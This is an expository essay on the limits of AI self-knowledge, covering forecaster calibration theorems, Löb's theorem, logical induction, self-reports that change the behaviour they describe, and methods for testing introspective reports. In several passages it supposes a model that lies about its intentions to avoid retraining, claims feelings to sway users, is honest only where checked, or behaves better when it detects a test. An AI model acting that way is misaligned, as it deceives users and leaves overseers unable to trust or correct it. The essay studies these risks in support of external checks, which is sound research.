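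A forecast's error is the outcome minus the forecast, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who says 30% expects an error of +0.7 with probability 30% and −0.3 with probability 70%, which averages zero. This is true every day, whatever happened before. He therefore expects his errors to cancel out over all days and over any subset he could pick before seeing the weather, such as the days on which he said 30%.

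Suppose an AI agent does 100 tasks. Before each one, it names a time by which it is 50% sure to have finished, and afterwards it learns the true time. It finishes 80 of them late. By the agent's own probabilities, the chance of so many late finishes was less than one in a billion. An observer would conclude that the agent underestimates how long its work takes, but a coherent agent could not conclude this about itself, because each estimate already took the earlier results into account. It would have to attribute the late finishes to bad luck and still expect to finish half of its next tasks on time.

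Coherence does not prevent learning. A forecaster who starts out treating every possible success rate as equally likely will, after *r* successes in *n* attempts, put the chance of another success at

(*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the forecast falls from its initial 50% to 33%. But the formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, and the forecaster never questions this. If successes and failures alternate, the forecasts approach 50% and look well calibrated overall, even though every attempt after a failure succeeds.

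In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that nobody could be coherent in this sense, because that would require anticipating every future event and discovery that might affect a forecast. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the outcomes. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a forecaster who judges a set of similar events without learning the outcomes expects to be well calibrated only if he regards the events as independent. A chatbot rarely learns whether its answers were right, and its errors often share a cause, so it could coherently suspect that it is miscalibrated. It still could not expect to be overconfident on balance. If it believed that its "80%" answers were right 60% of the time on average, it would have to say 60% to be coherent.

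Language models are not coherent. They often state one level of confidence and act on another, and a model can report 90% confidence while also stating that models like it are usually overconfident. Dawid thought the problem harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never regard it as infallible and will modify or replace it when its predictions fail. AI developers can likewise see and correct a miscalibration that a perfectly coherent model would have to dismiss.

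### When the outcome depends on the forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated no matter what happened, but left the possibility open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved it impossible. Once a forecaster's method is fixed, an opponent can work out each forecast and set the chance of rain to something else. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, give a simple example in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points, with a forecast of 40% wrong by 60 and a forecast of 70% wrong by 70.

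An evaluator could make a language model's stated confidence inaccurate by reading it before choosing the task. If the confidence is below 50%, the evaluator gives the model a task it can solve, and otherwise an impossible one.

The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between 30% and 60%. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that randomising can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of events. This holds even if the opponent knows the method, as long as they choose the outcome without seeing the coin toss.

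Foster and Hart later showed that the forecaster does not need randomness if the calibration score combines forecasts that are nearly equal. Against an opponent who makes the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. The event then happens every other time, so forecasts of about 50% match a frequency of 50%. The score is excellent, but anyone who knew the opponent's rule could have predicted every outcome.

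These methods need the results of past events to choose the next forecast, and self-examination cannot supply those results. In ordinary use, however, a task does not become harder because a model said it was confident. Oakes's proof rules out a guarantee of calibration for every possible sequence of tasks, but a model could still be well calibrated on the tasks people give it.

### A system cannot prove that all its proofs are right

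An AI agent might act only on what it can prove in a formal system, instead of relying on probabilities. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Before trusting the system, the agent would ideally use the system itself to prove that everything the system proves is true. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that shows this is impossible.

Write □P for "the system can prove P". For any system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem states:

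if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If it could prove this for every P, it could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1. It could then prove 0 = 1 itself, so it would be inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If the system can prove S, then P is true." Arithmetic can express such sentences. Assume the system proves □P → P.

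1. If the system could prove S, it could also prove □S, because proofs are checkable. S and □S together imply P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. Adding the assumption that □P → P, it proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is exactly what S states, so the system has proved S.
4. Since it has proved S, it can prove □S, and step 2 then gives P.

A system with true axioms and sound rules proves only true statements, even though it cannot prove this about itself, so the theorem does not show that the systems it covers are unreliable. A stronger system can prove it, but then the same question arises about the stronger system. Dan Willard has described systems that prove their own consistency, but they are much weaker than ordinary arithmetic and cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

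Löb's theorem limits a system's ability to prove that its own reasoning is sound, but not its ability to estimate how often it is right. A model can use test results to support a claim such as "I solve about 70% of problems like this one" without such a proof.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that trusts itself by degrees. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices (explained in a shorter account by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017). A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition. If the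 program stayed overconfident about some easily recognised type of statement, a trader could keep selling it overpriced shares, so it must eventually lose that bias.

A logical inductor also learns what its own probabilities are. Consider the sentence "Today this reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 80%", which goes against the reasoner's forecast, as the opponent does in the forecasting game. Traders gain by buying if the price is clearly below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and by selling if the price is clearly above, because it is then false. When the reasoner gets a new sentence of this kind every day, its probabilities for them converge on 80%.

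A reasoner's trust in its own future judgment is harder to define, because a seemingly reasonable rule fails for some sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities. The rule is that a reasoner who learns it will later give a claim a probability above 80% should give it at least 80% now. It fails for the sentence "My later probability for this sentence will be below 80%", because learning that the later probability will be above 80% shows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the reasoner know its future probabilities only approximately, and they prove that a logical inductor then trusts its later judgment.

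A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and the algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently. It also relies on a separate theorem prover to settle which statements are true, much as a weather forecaster relies on seeing the actual weather. Logical induction shows that justified self-trust is possible in principle, but not that a language model has it.

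### Reports that change what they describe

A self-report can also become false because the model made it. Let *r* be the rate of some behaviour that a model reports, and *b*(*r*) the rate at which it behaves that way after making the report. The report is accurate only if

*r* = *b*(*r*)

Suppose that a model reports how often it will give in when a user disputes a correct answer, and that it can still see this report while it works. Admitting to a high rate makes it more careful, so that (with invented numbers)

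*b*(*r*) = 0.6 − 0.5*r*

If the model reports that it will never give in, it gives in 60% of the time. A researcher measures this and corrects the report to 60%, but that lowers the true rate to 30%, so the new report is false even though the measurement was right. Correcting the report to 30% raises the rate to 45%, and further corrections give rates of 37.5%, 41.25% and so on. The reports converge on 40%, the solution of *r* = 0.6 − 0.5*r*, because each correction halves the error.

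In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) set out when an accurate prediction exists in such cases. If *b* is continuous, there is always at least one. On a graph, *b*(*r*) starts at or above the diagonal line *b* = *r* and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line. If *b* also changes by no more than a fixed fraction of any change in *r*, as in the example, there is exactly one accurate report, and repeated correction converges to it. Without that condition, correction can fail. If *b*(*r*) = 1 − *r*, a report of 50% is accurate, but correcting a report of 20% gives 80%, and correcting that gives 20% again, so the reports never settle.

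Sometimes no rate a model reports can be accurate, even if the model understands its situation perfectly. Suppose that a model always gives in unless its developer switches on a safeguard, which stops it completely, and that the developer does so whenever the reported rate is 50% or higher. The model will then give in every time if it reports a rate below 50%, and never if it reports any other rate. It could still describe the rule accurately: "I will give in unless you switch on the safeguard." An accurate rate would exist if the developer instead switched on the safeguard in a share of conversations equal to the reported rate *r*. The actual rate *b*(*r*) would then be 1 − *r*, so a report of 50% would be accurate.

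In other cases several reports would be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of forecasting a bank run when the published forecast influences whether customers withdraw their money. In their example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be correct if it were published. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the one that does the least harm.

A proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when predictions influence outcomes, these rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the outcome. In the example with *b*(*r*) = 0.6 − 0.5*r*, the expected Brier score is

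(*r* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

A forecaster normally can't control the last term, but here the report changes it. The best (lowest) score comes from reporting 42.5%, after which the model gives in only 38.75% of the time. Exaggerating slightly improves the score because the model then gives in less often, which makes its behaviour more predictable. The incentive is small here, but Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations. They recommend scoring each report against behaviour that is held fixed, then measuring the behaviour again and repeating. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an accurate report.

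The problem disappears when the behaviour doesn't depend on the report. Researchers can ask for a prediction in one conversation and measure the behaviour in another, or ask for a report on work that is already finished. The problem returns when the report is part of the training. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, fine-tuned models to predict a behaviour, and the fine-tuning changed that behaviour.

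### The same words can have different causes

A model that says "I would never deceive you" may be describing itself honestly, repeating a phrase that its training rewarded, or lying so that its developer will not retrain it. The words are the same in each case, so a reader cannot tell from them which explanation is true. Expressions of doubt are ambiguous too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a model that writes "I am uncertain about this answer" may only be imitating how people write in similar situations.

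A statement is strong evidence for an explanation only if it is much more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. A passed self-check, for example, means little if wrong answers also pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when asked about deceptive intentions, a trustworthy model denies them 99% of the time and admits them 1% of the time, while a deceptive model denies them 90% of the time and admits them 10% of the time. A denial then raises the odds that the model is trustworthy by a factor of only 1.1, while an admission lowers them by a factor of 10. So self-reports are weak evidence mainly when they are reassuring. Admissions can be good evidence, unless training has also taught the model to make false ones.

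In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed a way to make self-reports more trustworthy. They wanted to know whether AI systems have states that would matter morally, such as pain or desires, which nobody can check directly. They considered existing models' reports uninformative on this question because models imitate human writing and human raters reward some answers about consciousness and penalise others. For example, a romantic chatbot might learn to claim emotions because its users like it to.

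They propose starting with questions about the model that researchers can check, such as which of two topics it knows more about, whether it wrote a given text, or which part of the prompt most influenced its answer. Developers would train the model to answer these correctly, without rewarding or penalizing its statements about pain or consciousness. They would keep whole categories of checkable questions out of training. If the model also answered those correctly, it might have learned a general ability to examine itself, and its answers to uncheckable questions would deserve more weight.

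Perez and Long add a control to test whether the answers depend on self-examination. A second copy of the model gets similar training, but on questions about things other than itself. For example, the first copy is trained to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", and the control is trained to answer the same question without "your". If both copies are equally likely to report feeling pain, the training in self-examination contributed nothing to that answer. If the first copy is much more likely to report it, that copy may have detected something in its own states.

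Other recommended checks are asking leading questions in opposite directions, comparing many slightly different versions of a model, and looking inside the network for a state that could have caused the report. Contradictory answers to "You're conscious, right?" and "You aren't conscious, right?" would show that the wording determines the answer. Consistent answers prove much less, because a memorised phrase or a careful lie can also be consistent. Different versions of a model may agree only because they learned from the same text.

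The method depends on honesty carrying over from questions researchers can check to questions they cannot. A model that was honest only where it expected a check would pass every test and could still lie about the rest. Perez and Long recognise that an AI might claim feelings to persuade a user to help it with a task. They suggest training models to be truthful in general, or using models that do not pursue long-term goals. They also recognise that training can change the state a model is reporting. If a developer rewards a model both for being truthful and for saying it has a certain preference, the easiest way for the model to do both is to acquire the preference. Perez and Long say they are not confident that self-reports can become reliable enough.

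Training Blandfort and Pawar's models to predict their own replies hardly improved what they said about their general conduct, so skill at one kind of question about oneself may not extend to another. Even accurate reports may not come from self-examination. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which classifiers that saw only a model's input matched several results that had looked like introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore calls for evidence from inside the network that a report and the state it describes share a cause. Experiments that alter internal states also give limited evidence about ordinary self-reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight small open models, warns that a model's ability to report an artificial disturbance supports only indirect conclusions about its undisturbed computation.

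Users can check many practical claims without deciding whether the AI's report was sincere. For example, an agent's log can show whether it opened a file. The argument applies most strongly to claims about intentions, inner states and conduct that nobody observes.

### A rate that no single computation contains

Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that models predict their general behavior badly because no single computation contains the rate at which a model behaves a certain way across many situations. This is their interpretation of the results, not a finding.

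A language model writes each token by running its network once over the text so far, and how often it gives in to users results from many such runs in different conversations. The model's weights determine how it acts in each conversation, but the rate itself may not be stored anywhere. Similarly, a chess program contains everything needed to choose its moves, but no line of its code records how often it exchanges queens, so finding out requires having it play games and counting the exchanges.

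A model could try to estimate the rate by imagining many situations, deciding what it would do in each, and counting, so no single run would have to contain the answer. This might work if the imagined situations resembled the real ones, but Blandfort and Pawar found that resemblance hard to achieve. They generated new scenarios from a description of each situation and measured what the models actually did in them. The results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original tests. The one exception was the tests of blackmail and similar acts, where the correlation was 0.56. Imagined behaviour in invented scenarios is unlikely to be a better predictor than real behaviour in them.

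A more serious objection is that models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* cites experiments in which models learned a policy or a rule for sorting examples and could then state it, although they had not learned it in words. These tendencies, too, appear only across many situations. The conjecture might still hold if a model applies a simple learned rule in every run, so that the rule is always available to report, while how often it gives in depends on many influences that vary between conversations. But then the conjecture would cover only some dispositions, and nobody yet knows which.

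Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests. One compares two ways of giving a model the same information. In the first, the model sees all the questions in a category at once and estimates how often it would give in. In the second, it predicts its response to each question separately, and software averages the predictions. If the second method works better, the difficulty is in combining many cases into a rate. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to predict a model's rates from its internal activity. If it succeeded, the model would have the information but not report it. If it failed, the conjecture would gain support, although the classifier might have been trained on the wrong part of that activity.

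Even if the conjecture is true, a model could learn its rates from an outside source. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model that can look up a record of its past behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection. The conjecture also leaves open whether a model can judge how likely a single answer is to be right, since the doubt about that answer may be active while the model writes it.

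### Which limits an external check removes

An external check removes a limit completely when it can establish whether the claim is true. With enough results from one kind of task, a developer can correct a model's stated confidence on such tasks, even if the model has no way to notice the error. A developer can also use a log to establish which files an agent opened, whatever caused the agent to say that it had read them all. When a report changes the behaviour it describes, researchers can measure the behaviour again after the report, or keep the model from seeing the report while it works. If no accurate report exists, measurement will not create one, so the people who use the report must change how they respond to it.

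An outside check cannot remove the doubt that Löb's theorem leaves. An independent proof checker can certify an agent's reasoning, but then somebody has to trust the checker. In practice the remaining doubt can be small, because a short program that many people have examined is easier to trust than a large network that nobody fully understands.

External checks reduce uncertainty about a model's intentions and inner states but do not remove it. Evidence from inside the network can show that a report is more likely to be honest than to be a memorised phrase. But researchers have to decide which internal pattern counts as an intention to deceive, and they cannot confirm that choice by asking the model.

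Claims about how a model behaves across all situations also stay uncertain, because tests cover only a sample. If a model resists pressure in each of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be nearly 1%, since a model that gave in 1% of the time would pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million similar conversations, that rate would mean almost 10,000 failures. This calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it detects a test.
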